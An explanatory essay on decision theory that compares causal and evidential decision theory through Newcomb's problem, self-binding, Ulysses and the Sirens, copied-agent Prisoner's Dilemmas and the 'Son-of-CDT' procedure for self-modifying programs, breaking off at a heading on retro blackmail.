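# Changing how an agent decides without changing what it values

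## What is a decision procedure, and how does it differ from a utility function?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options. An agent is anything that acts on beliefs and preferences, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Textbook problems usually hold the agent's preferences and way of reasoning fixed, so the only question is which option it should take. But some agents can act on themselves. A person who expects their resolve to weaken tomorrow can prepare for it today, and a program that can edit its own code can change the part that makes its choices. Such a change may affect what the agent wants, or only how it gets from its wants to a choice. Separating an idealised agent into its parts helps distinguish the two.

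### The parts of an idealised agent

*Newcomb's Problem* (2019), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, describes the standard picture, in which options, probabilities and values go in and a recommendation comes out. The situation supplies the options, and the agent supplies the probabilities, the values and the step from input to output. That step is easy to overlook because in most problems everyone takes it the same way.

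A utility function represents what an agent values as a numerical ranking of complete outcomes. If the agent dislikes risk, a complete outcome has to include the risk it ran, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry points out when it warns against defining outcomes too narrowly. The agent's beliefs are the probabilities it assigns to the various states of the world, and to each outcome given a state and an act. The decision procedure is the rule that takes the utility function, the beliefs and the options and returns a choice.

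Two agents with the same utilities and probabilities can choose differently if they follow different decision rules. Suppose two gamblers want only money and agree on the odds of every horse. One picks the bet with the best average return. The other looks at the worst that could happen under each bet and picks the least bad.

The two rules at the centre of the debate over self-change are closely related. Under both, the agent maximises expected utility: it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products and takes the act with the highest total. The rules differ in which probability the agent uses, and this difference shows only in unusual cases.

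### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted this choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing and left it empty if she predicted two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents, and the agent knows all of this. It cares only about money and values each additional dollar equally.

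| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act on whose performance expected utility is highest, counting the act as evidence. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two so that they differ in a single term. In slightly changed letters, the agent chooses the act *a* that maximises:

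EDT: Σₛ P(s | a) · Σₒ P(o | s, a) · u(o)

CDT: Σₛ P(s) · Σₒ P(o | s, a) · u(o)

Here *s* is a state of the world that the agent cannot see and its act does not cause; in Newcomb's problem, it is whether the opaque box is full. The outcome *o* is the amount of money the agent leaves with, and u(o) is the utility of that outcome. P(o | s, a) is the probability of the outcome given the state and the act, and each Σ sums over all states or all outcomes. The formulas differ in their first term, which is either P(s | a), the probability of the state given that the agent performs *a*, or P(s), the probability of the state with no act assumed.

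An EDT agent updates its beliefs about what is in the box based on the act it is considering, while a CDT agent does not. This version of CDT uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method for reasoning about interventions. The method represents the world as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, removes every arrow that leads into the act, sets the act directly, and then follows only the arrows that lead out of it. No arrow runs from the act to the opaque box, so the probabilities of its contents stay the same.

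Suppose two agents have the same beliefs and the same utility function, with utility equal to dollars. Before deliberating, each thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses, so the opaque box is full with probability 0.99 given one-boxing, 0.01 given two-boxing, and 0.5 overall.

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
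| EDT | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 |
| CDT | 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 | 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000 |

The EDT agent takes one box and the CDT agent takes both. The figure of 0.5 is only an example. Whatever probability *p* the CDT agent gives to a full box, its expected payoff is $1,000,000*p* for one-boxing and $1,000,000*p* + $1,000 for two-boxing. The EDT agent would still take one box if the predictor were less accurate. For a predictor that is right 75% of the time, *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives expected payoffs of $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing. The two payoffs are equal at an accuracy of 50.05%, and the EDT agent one-boxes whenever the predictor is more accurate than that.

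The EDT agent reasons that leaving the $1,000 is good evidence of a million in the other box, since nearly everyone who leaves it finds a million there. The CDT agent reasons that the million is already there or already missing, and that in either case taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports the causal argument by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wishes the agent well. She would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one was full or empty, so the agent hardly needs to hear her advice. Two-boxers accept that one-boxers end up richer, but argue that this doesn't show one-boxing makes people rich, just as the wealth of business-class passengers doesn't show that flying business class does. One-boxers reply that the only goal in the problem was to get as much money as possible, and that they got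 more. Philosophers have disagreed about the problem for more than fifty years. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing, with the rest committing to neither.

The reasoning that favors one-boxing seems less reliable in another case that Everitt and colleagues discuss. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and cannot cause an infection, but people who pet kittens are more likely to have the parasite. A CDT agent pets the kitten, while an EDT agent refuses because petting it would be evidence of infection. Refusing has no effect on the agent's health.

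### Is the difference really in the rule?

EDT and CDT assign the same value to outcomes such as receiving a million dollars. James Joyce, a philosopher who proved a general theorem covering both rules, holds that they share one account of valuing and disagree only about the "epistemic perspective" from which an agent should assess its acts. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, build on his point with a single expected-utility formula that leaves one term unspecified, the probability that an outcome would come about if the agent performed the act. EDT and CDT define that term differently.

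An EDT agent and a CDT agent can have the same beliefs and still decide differently, though Joyce's phrase might suggest that the difference lies in their beliefs. Both P(s | a) and P(s) can be calculated from the same set of probabilities, as in the worked example, and the agents differ in which of the two they use. A CDT agent also needs beliefs about what causes what. An EDT agent can hold those causal beliefs too, but its rule doesn't use them.

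A well-known defence of EDT by the philosopher Ellery Eells illustrates a difference of belief, because it changes the probabilities that go into the rule and leaves the rule as it was. Eells argued that an agent who knows its own desires and beliefs already has whatever evidence its choice could give about the prediction. For such an agent, the box is equally likely to be full whichever act it chooses, so EDT favours taking both boxes. Critics answer that some agents lack this self-knowledge, and that a rule of rational choice should serve them too.

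A CDT agent and an EDT agent can want the same things in the sense that they can share a utility function, which ranks outcomes. In another sense they value acts differently, because an EDT agent ranks acts by how welcome the news of them would be and a CDT agent does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who distinguished the two theories in 1978, based both ways of scoring an act on a single assessment of fully specified outcomes.

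### Ulysses and the Sirens

The other standard example, Ulysses and the Sirens, has no predictor. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to hold their course whatever he does. When he hears the song, he fights the ropes and tries to join the Sirens, but the crew follow their orders and he survives.

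Ulysses prefers to sail past the Sirens until he hears their song, and then he prefers to go to them. He is time-inconsistent, which means that an agent's best plan for a later time is not what it will choose when that time comes. Some ways of discounting future rewards produce the same inconsistency without any outside influence like the song. The story leaves open whether the song changes what Ulysses values or only takes away his ability to act on it.

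For both Ulysses and the agent in Newcomb's problem, the course that looks best *ex ante*, meaning before the prediction, observation or temptation in question, differs from the one the agent takes on the spot. Ex ante, the better course for Ulysses is to sail on. In Newcomb's problem it is to one-box, as Cooper and colleagues note, though for a CDT agent this holds only if the earlier time comes before the predictor has gathered the information she needs.

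### Acting on one's future self

A policy is a complete map from what the agent might observe to what it would do. Ulysses would like his policy to include "if I hear the song, sail on", but left to himself he would follow one that includes "if I hear the song, go to it".

Different decision procedures can produce the same policy over a wide range of situations, so a policy is distinct from the procedure that produces it. EDT and CDT agents with the same utilities and beliefs act alike wherever an act is correlated only with what it causes, which is the case in most of ordinary life. An observer could watch both agents for years and see no difference until their payoffs depended on a prediction of their choices.

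An agent modifies itself when it acts to change its own later policy, procedure or utility function. It binds itself when it fixes a later choice in advance so that its later self cannot reconsider it. The two often go together, but either can happen alone. The ropes that tie Ulysses to the mast bind him without changing his utility function or his procedure. A program that rewrites its rule but can still rewrite it again later has modified itself without binding itself.

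An agent that wants its later self to act differently can do four things about it.

A change to how an agent decides can remove options without changing what the agent values. When Ulysses has himself tied to the mast, the ropes stop him from going to the Sirens, but he still wants to go as much as he would without them.

An agent can attach a penalty to an option without removing the option. Suppose a CDT agent on its way to Newcomb's problem signs an enforceable contract to forfeit $2,000 if it takes both boxes. One-boxing still comes to 1,000,000*p*, but two-boxing now comes to 1,000,000*p* − 1,000, so the agent takes one box. The contract changed the payoff for two-boxing, but the agent's utility function and decision rule are the same as before.

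An agent can change its decision procedure without changing its utility function. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent using causal decision theory (CDT) that will soon play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate (each gets 2) than if they both defect (each gets 1). If the agent gets the chance before it is copied, it rewrites itself to cooperate, because the rewrite will then cause both copies to cooperate. It values only its own payoff, both before and after the change.

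An agent can also change its values. Suppose Circe had offered Ulysses a drug instead of advice, and the drug would make him rank staying aboard above joining the Sirens even while he listened. If he took it, he would need no ropes. He would still follow the rule of choosing whatever he ranked highest, but his ranking would have changed.

When an agent takes only one box in Newcomb's problem, it can be hard to tell why from the choice alone. The agent may have lost access to the clear box, be avoiding a fine, be following a different decision rule, or have come to dislike small sums. The differences show up in other situations. A contract about the two boxes has no bearing on a Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas a new decision rule applies to every problem the agent meets. The differences also show up in how the agent later regards the choice. Ulysses strains against the ropes because at that moment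 he judges that he should not be bound. An agent with a new decision procedure has no such conflict, because its own reasoning now reaches the conclusion its earlier self wanted.

Ropes and contracts leave an agent's utility function unchanged, but the drug alters it. It is harder to say whether an agent keeps its goals when it changes its decision procedure. By the definitions given here, its utility function stays the same, since it still ranks the same outcomes in the same order. Yet the new agent will sometimes turn down $1,000 that the old one would have taken, and Soares and Fallenstein argue that preferences alone do not determine what an agent is aiming at. They use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its method of working out what would happen under each option. By that definition, a new method gives the agent a new target even if its preferences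 stay the same.

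## Why would a causal decision theorist choose to stop being one?

A CDT agent that faces Newcomb's problem takes both boxes and usually finds the opaque one empty. Suppose the agent learns about the problem a day early, before the predictor has examined the agent. It can still change how it will choose, and CDT strongly favors doing so because the change would probably cause the predictor to fill the opaque box. The agent can make this change without doubting CDT or changing what it values.

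### Binding before the prediction

Suppose the predictor will examine the agent at noon and then prepare the opaque box. At eleven the agent can press a button that irrevocably commits it to taking only the opaque box. Pressing the button affects her prediction, because she will be examining an agent that is going to take one box. She is right 99% of the time, so an agent that presses it can expect $990,000.

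If the agent doesn't press the button, it knows it will follow CDT and take both boxes. The predictor will probably predict this, so the agent can expect only $11,000. Binding itself is therefore worth $979,000 to the agent, and by CDT it should press the button at any price below that.

Once the box is ready, the comparison comes out the other way.

| When the agent compares | One box | Both boxes | Better by CDT |
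|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box, by $979,000 |
| Afterwards, if the box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Both boxes, by $1,000 |
| Afterwards, if the box is empty | $0 | $1,000 | Both boxes, by $1,000 |

An EDT agent uses the figures in the top row at the moment of choice. A CDT agent uses the same figures at eleven o'clock, but does so because the button still influences what goes into the box. If the predictor's accuracy is *q*, binding is worth $1,000,000(2*q* − 1) − $1,000. This is $499,000 when the predictor is right 75% of the time, and it is positive for any accuracy above 50.05%.

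After noon, an agent that had pressed the button would pay up to $1,000 for a key that undid its effect. If the predictor knew such a key was for sale, she would expect the agent to buy it, so she would leave the box empty. The binding is therefore worth having only if the agent can't undo it later, even when it judges that it should.

The figure of $979,000 depends on the agent foreseeing its own two-boxing and expecting the predictor to foresee it too. An agent with no opinion about the prediction might give even odds that the box is full. It would then value staying unbound at $501,000 and the button at $489,000. Everitt and colleagues use such even odds in a version where the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract under which it owes $2,000 if it takes both boxes. They also assume that the predictor is certain to predict one-boxing once the agent has signed.

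| | Value by CDT | Value by EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, then take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, then take both | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Refuse, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Refuse, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 |

The CDT agent signs, provided the predictor hasn't yet made her prediction, and then takes one box. The EDT agent would take one box anyway, so it doesn't sign and keeps its $300,000.

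The contract changes the CDT agent's incentives but not its decision procedure. If someone cancelled the contract after the prediction, the agent would go back to taking both boxes. An agent that expects to face many predictors, without knowing in advance what each will offer, would need a new contract each time. It could avoid this by changing its decision procedure instead.

A CDT agent does not want to bind itself against every act that is evidence of a bad outcome. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) describes a gene that makes people fond of chewing gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum helps protect against the abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with 99% of non-chewers, and among non-carriers the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewers still die more often overall, because most of them carry the gene. A CDT agent offered a binding pledge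 to avoid gum would decline, since the pledge would leave its genes unchanged and take away the gum's protection.

Gibbard and Harper treated Newcomb's problem and cases of this sort as structurally the same, and two-boxers often use the similarity to argue that leaving $1,000 behind is as silly as giving up gum. Yudkowsky argues that the structures differ, because a CDT agent would pledge to take one box but would not pledge to give up gum. A two-boxer can grant this, because the comparison was only meant to hold after the prediction, when neither act can affect what the agent cares about most.

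### The copied agent

Soares and Fallenstein get the same odd result as in Newcomb's problem without relying on a predictor's uncanny talent. Their agent is about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. In their fuller version, the agent has a second chance to rewrite itself after it has been copied.

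| Time | What happens | What CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent can rewrite itself | Rewrite, so as to cooperate |
| 2 | Someone copies the agent | |
| 3 | Each of the two agents can rewrite itself | Make no change |
| 4 | The two play the game | Defect, if still following CDT |

At time 1, the agent can change how it decides. Both players will inherit the change, which will raise the agent's payoff from 1 to 2, so the agent makes it.

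Suppose the agent missed its chance and the copying has gone ahead. At time 3 it can still make the same edit. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, the agent expects 2*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, from defecting. The edit would therefore lower its expected payoff by 1 whatever *p* is, so the agent doesn't make it. The other player reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

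The agent has the same preferences at both times. It need not have learned anything important in between, because it already knew at time 1 that someone would copy it. Even at time 3, it knows that its twin will decide as it does. But under CDT the agent judges an act by what it causes, and an edit at time 3 changes only one player, whereas an edit at time 1 would have changed both.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent's optimization target has changed even though its preferences have not, a change they call drift. At time 1, the agent maximises its payoff according to a causal picture in which its act affects both players. At time 3, it maximises the same payoff according to a new picture, in which it cannot affect the other player's choice. The agent can foresee this drift at time 1 and, according to CDT, should prevent it by tying its later choices to its time 1 picture.

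"Drift" suggests that something has gone wrong, but a causal decision theorist can describe the case without implying that. Someone who follows the rule "walk to the nearest shop" heads for different shops over the course of a day, though the rule never changes. Likewise, the CDT agent always does what will help most from its current position. Soares and Fallenstein also accept that an outsider who could edit only one of the two programs after the copying should make it defect, which is how the agent at time 3 treats its own edit. But they object that the agent isn't an outsider, because the reasoning that determines its choice also determines its twin's.

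Whichever description one prefers, the agent at time 1 can be certain that its later self will share its preferences and reason without error, and still expect that self to give up a point it could have had.

### Theories that do not recommend themselves

The philosopher Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a procedure for making decisions is itself a decision problem, so an agent can use a decision theory to choose which decision theory to use. Drawing on Skyrms and on later work by Christopher Meacham, Soares and Fallenstein call a theory "self-recommending" if an agent using it to make this choice would choose that same theory. CDT is not self-recommending when the agent expects to face predictors that have not yet examined it or copies that have not yet been made. In a world without such predictors or copies, an agent using CDT would have no reason of this kind to replace it.

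Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne showed in 2004 that the ability to bind oneself can matter even when nobody is predicting anything. In one of their puzzles, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one after another. She likes apple, but she will lose her place in Eden if she eats infinitely many slices. No single slice makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she does better to accept each one. She accepts them all and God expels her. The three philosophers held that Eve had reasoned perfectly well but lacked a way to bind herself to stopping.

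Simon Burgess took a similar view of Newcomb's problem, also in 2004. He divided it into a stage before the predictor gathers her information and a stage after. During the first stage the agent can still influence the prediction and should commit itself to taking one box. During the second it can no longer influence the prediction, so it should take both boxes if it is still free to. Burgess saw no contradiction in this advice, since the agent faces a different problem at each stage.

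In 2010, Meacham objected to the excuse that an agent who does badly by following a rule would have done fine if it could have bound itself. He argued that the same excuse would cover many rules in other disputes. He thought defenders of standard decision theory should give it up, and he described a rule under which an agent acts as it would have bound itself to act.

EDT has the same weakness, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a case called Newcomb's Soda. Experimenters will give the agent one of two sodas at random. The chocolate soda creates an unnoticeable desire for chocolate ice cream, and the vanilla soda creates an unnoticeable desire for vanilla. Everyone who gets the chocolate soda will later receive $1,000,000. After drinking the soda, the agent picks an ice cream and receives $1,000 for picking vanilla. Among earlier participants, 90% of those who picked chocolate ice cream had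 drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who picked vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

When an EDT agent chooses its ice cream after drinking the soda, chocolate is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 to it and vanilla is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so it eats chocolate. Before it drinks the soda, committing to a flavour gives it no evidence about which soda it will get. Committing to chocolate is then worth $500,000 and committing to vanilla $501,000, so the EDT agent would bind itself to vanilla if it could. A CDT agent eats vanilla with or without a commitment. If wanting to bind oneself counts against a theory, it counts against EDT as well as CDT.

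### Can it be rational to make oneself act irrationally?

Everyone in this debate agrees that a CDT agent should press the button at eleven o'clock. They disagree about whether it is rational for the agent to then take a single box, since the predictor has already made her prediction. Gibbard and Harper held that it is irrational and that the predictor pays people for being irrational, and the philosopher David Lewis agreed. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Burgess and Joyce accept that a rational agent's choices may be inconsistent over time. On this view, it can be rational to turn oneself into someone who will later act irrationally, just as it can be rational to take a sleeping pill that will make one unable to think.

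Derek Parfit gave the best-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), building on an idea of the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one until he opens his safe. The police are on their way but will take too long. Handing over the gold is also dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to stop them identifying him. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. Soon he is reeling around the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and asking him to kill them. Threats and torture no longer work on him, so the robber can't make him open the safe and has good reason to leave before the police arrive.

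Taking the drug was the most rational thing the man could have done, but that doesn't make it rational to ask a gunman to shoot one's children, and hardly anyone would say it does. Parfit called this kind of case "rational irrationality". If he is right, having good reason to acquire a disposition does not show that the acts it leads to are rational, and the CDT agent's one-boxing could be like the drugged man's raving. Parfit also denied that a theory must be false if people do better by not following it, since a theory about what people have reason to do can be true and still imply that they should become people who ignore it.

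In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), Joyce answered the charge that two-boxers are poor by imagining Irene, who took one box and has $1,000,000, and Rachel, who took both and has $1,000. When Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich, Rachel says that the predictor never put a million in her box, so $1,000 was the most she could have left with. Rachel may envy Irene for having had a full box in front of her, and may even wish that she had been the sort of person for whom the predictor fills it. But she has no reason to wish that she had left the $1,000 behind, and Irene would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both boxes.

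In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), a billionaire offers someone $1,000,000 for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention at midnight, and if it is there, the money will be in the bank by morning. The person doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. Kavka rules out tricks such as betting heavily on one's own drinking or hiring a hypnotist.

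Most people would put up with a day's illness for a million dollars, but the money is hard to win. A clear-headed person knows that when the afternoon comes, the money will already be in the account or not, and drinking will bring only illness. Such a person expects not to drink, and it is hard to intend to do something while firmly expecting not to do it. Someone may have excellent reasons to intend an act but no reason to do it, and Kavka concluded that people cannot form intentions at will, because their intentions depend on the reasons they see for the act itself.

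For a CDT agent, the puzzle means that firmly deciding to take one box won't be enough. If the agent expects to drop its resolution, it hasn't really resolved to take one box, and a good predictor will notice. The agent has to change something, whether by signing a contract, pressing a button or rewriting its own code.

### If the disposition is rational, is the act?

David Gauthier took the opposite view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared straightforward maximisers, who do whatever serves them best at each moment, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return, even when cheating would benefit them more. He assumed that people can partly tell which kind others are, so constrained maximisers often recognise each other and are only sometimes fooled.

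Suppose that half the population are constrained maximisers, the other half are straightforward maximisers, and the payoffs are those of the copied agent's game. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When a straightforward maximiser meets a constrained one, it fools the constrained one with probability *q*. Everyone gets 1 by default. A constrained maximiser gains an extra 1 when it cooperates with another and loses 1 when it is fooled, so its expected payoff is 1 + *p*/2 − *q*/2. A straightforward maximiser gains an extra 2 when it fools a constrained one, so its expected payoff is 1 + *q*. The constrained disposition has the higher expected payoff when *p* is more than three times *q*.

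Gauthier also claimed that if a disposition to choose is rational, so are the choices that express it. He thought the point of being rational is to do as well as possible over one's life. However carefully they calculate, straightforward maximisers exclude themselves from arrangements that others benefit from.

Parfit's robbery challenges Gauthier's claim. A defender of Gauthier can answer that the drugged man no longer deliberates, so he has no disposition to *choose* in Gauthier's sense. Threats are harder for Gauthier's defender to explain away. Someone might benefit from becoming the sort of person who always carries out threats, because others would then give in. But eventually someone refuses, and carrying out the threat would ruin both parties. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to carry it out. By 1994 he had changed his mind and proposed a narrower test, on which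 it is rational to follow through with a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Keeping a profitable promise passes this test, as does drinking Kavka's toxin after collecting the million, but carrying out a failed threat does not.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their own theory, functional decision theory, under which an agent acts as it would have bound itself to act. One of their arguments for it is that binding oneself is often difficult. An agent has to see the problem coming and have some device for committing itself, which may be expensive. They illustrate this with a hitchhiker example, which they also credit to Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take it to the city only if it is going to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can tell a lie from the truth with 99% accuracy. A CDT agent knows that once it is safe it will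 have nothing to gain by paying, so it can't honestly promise to pay, and she drives on. The agent would gladly have bound itself to pay, but it has no way to do so in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if binding would have been rational, then it is also rational to behave predictably as though one were bound, at no extra expense.

Their other main argument is that the correct theory of rational choice should endorse its own use. CDT advises an agent to stop using it for future problems of this type as soon as the agent can. They find it odd to call a theory correct if you would rather your own daughter followed a different theory because it would get her more of what she wanted.

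Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and advised major revisions, replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that it conflates two questions. An engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime should ask which decision rule to give it. The agent, once it is in a particular situation, should ask which available act is best. The answers can differ, as in Schwarz's example of someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never be in such a position again. The blackmailer is good at predicting who will pay, so people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to someone who already has the letter, because they can no longer avoid getting it. He thinks it would be insane not to pay, while Yudkowsky and Soares think paying would be irrational, and he admits that neither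 side can prove its case from neutral premises. Gauthier's narrower test seems to favour paying, since refusing at that point leaves the victim worse off than if they had never had a policy of refusing.

Schwarz argues that even the engineer's question has no single answer. Someone might punish agents that follow functional decision theory, and in that environment an engineer should build something else. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this. One could invent a predictor who rewards people for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet, but nobody would adopt alphabetical decision-making for that reason. They still regard Newcomb's problem as a fair test, because the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how it decides. Any agent that predictably takes one box gets the million. Schwarz answers that a causal decision theorist will not accept this account of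 fairness, since the payoff also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent cannot control.

An engineer could also get much of the benefit by changing the agent's values. Schwarz points out that if each prisoner in a Prisoner's Dilemma cares as much about the other's sentence as about their own, both can stay silent while following CDT. Similarly, a proud victim who would rather ruin a blackmailer than submit will refuse to pay. Schwarz himself would build a CDT agent that cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he doesn't mind because he thinks the situation almost never arises.

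A case from Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) is a stronger challenge to CDT, because a CDT agent goes wrong by the standard it favours. The clear box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

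| | Predicted one box | Predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

The agent trusts the predictor, so it will bet "right" when the time comes and end up in the top row or the third. But whatever the prediction was, taking both boxes and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than the top row, and taking one box and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than the third. The usual argument for two-boxing is that one should never take an option that is sure to be worse than a known alternative. Here a CDT agent takes such an option over two steps, and Ahmed concludes that two-boxers have no good reason to insist on the principle for a single step.

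Schwarz responds in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that the agent never chooses between rows. It controls only what it does now, and it should treat its later bet as it would treat another person's act. Two strangers who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma also end up worse off than if both had cooperated, and that doesn't show that either of them chose badly. This position is consistent and fits what the copied agent does at time 3. But it requires the agent to regard its own choice an hour from now as a stranger's, even when its beliefs and desires will be the same, and people who plan a week ahead don't normally think that way.

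Yudkowsky gives another argument against the same point. An agent that settles on one box before the prediction and an agent that settles on it at the last moment receive the same payoff, because the predictor foresees both decisions. A causal decision theorist will object that the early decider caused the million to be there, while the late one only collected it. But an EDT agent could similarly say of Newcomb's Soda that a late decision to eat vanilla is bad news and an early one isn't, so the two differ even though their payoffs are the same. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who dismisses the EDT agent's excuse should dismiss the CDT agent's as well. He concedes that this assumes decisions made at different times should be compared by their outcomes, and that he has not yet argued for that assumption. A causal decision theorist can reject it on the ground that a decision can bring about an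 outcome, while news of an outcome cannot.

A CDT program that rewrites its own code before the prediction is made collects the million as reliably as a program built on Gauthier's principles or on those of Yudkowsky and Soares. It may still believe that one-boxing is a profitable defect it has installed in itself, or the rewrite may remove that belief too. The theories differ on what an agent should do if it first hears of the problem when the boxes are already on the table. Burgess and Joyce say it should take both, while Yudkowsky and Soares say it should take one, even though it never had an earlier chance to bind itself.

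## What procedure would a causal decision theorist adopt instead?

A CDT agent that can rewrite itself before a predictor examines it will make itself take one box. It picks its new procedure by CDT, so it counts only what the rewrite will cause. The new procedure takes one box against predictors who get their information after the rewrite, but both boxes against equally accurate predictors who got theirs earlier. The agent therefore does not become an EDT agent or a follower of functional decision theory, and the rule it starts with still matters.

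### A procedure with a date in it

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives the example of a program that follows CDT, gains the power to edit its own code at 7am, and will face Newcomb's problem at 9am. The article is on a reference site where supporters of logical decision theory (LDT) set out their views. LDT is a family of theories, including functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as though it were fixing the output of its decision algorithm everywhere at once, even where someone is predicting that output.

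At 7am the program compares the codes it could install. If the predictor will scan it at 8am, she will read the new code, so installing one-boxing code makes a full box likely. If she scanned it at 6am, the program assigns some probability *p* to the box being full, and nothing it installs can change *p*.

| | Install one-boxing | Install two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Scan at 8am | $990,000 | $11,000 |
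| Scan at 6am | $1,000,000*p* | $1,000,000*p* + $1,000 |

The program therefore installs code that takes one box after an 8am scan and both boxes after a 6am scan.

The predictor can be as accurate scanning at 6am as at 8am, because she can see that the program is about to get an editor, work out what it will install, and predict its choice at 9am. The program will take both boxes against her, so she nearly always leaves the opaque one empty. A program disposed to install plain one-boxing would probably have found a million there. The CDT program can know all this at 7am and still not install plain one-boxing, because doing so would only be a good sign about what she saw at 6am.

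A CDT agent that could write any decision procedure for its successor would write what supporters of LDT call "Son-of-CDT". For an agent that gets an editor for its own code at 7am, Arbital summarises the procedure as "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am". In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the edited program cooperates with a copy made after 7am but defects against a copy made at 6am, even though the older copy also got an editor at 7am and installed identical code.

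The program doesn't need a list of the problems it will meet. It only has to tie its later choices to its causal picture at 7am, which is Soares and Fallenstein's remedy for drift. In symbols, an agent that rewrites itself at time *t* installs the policy π that maximises

Σₒ Pₜ(o | do(π)) · u(o)

where Pₜ stands for its beliefs at time *t*, and do(π) means that it installs π by an intervention of Pearl's kind, which leaves everything earlier as it was.

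Arbital's *Son of CDT* applies the same test to a CDT agent that writes a separate program instead of editing itself. The new program takes one box if a predictor examines it, but takes both if the predictor examined the original agent and worked out from it what the new program would be like. The moment of its creation has a "magical significance" for the new program, and any agents it creates will treat that same moment as significant too.

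The 7am program would keep its date if it could edit itself again at 10am. Moving the date forward to 10am would make it take both boxes after an 8am scan, which by its own calculation would lose it $979,000. Moving the date back to 5am would make it leave $1,000 behind after a 6am scan and gain nothing in return. But a CDT program that can first edit itself at 10am will choose 10am as its date and take both boxes after an 8am scan. The two programs will therefore always respond differently to that scan, even if they started with the same rule, beliefs and utility function.

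Arbital calls this ugly. It compares Son-of-CDT to a theory of belief that says to follow the evidence about everything except claims made by Fred from accounting, which should always be believed. A causal decision theorist can answer that the successor is a tool, so it is acceptable for it to be ugly. From that point of view, 7am is not an arbitrary time either, because it is the first moment when the program could affect what predictors would find.

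### Retro Blackmail

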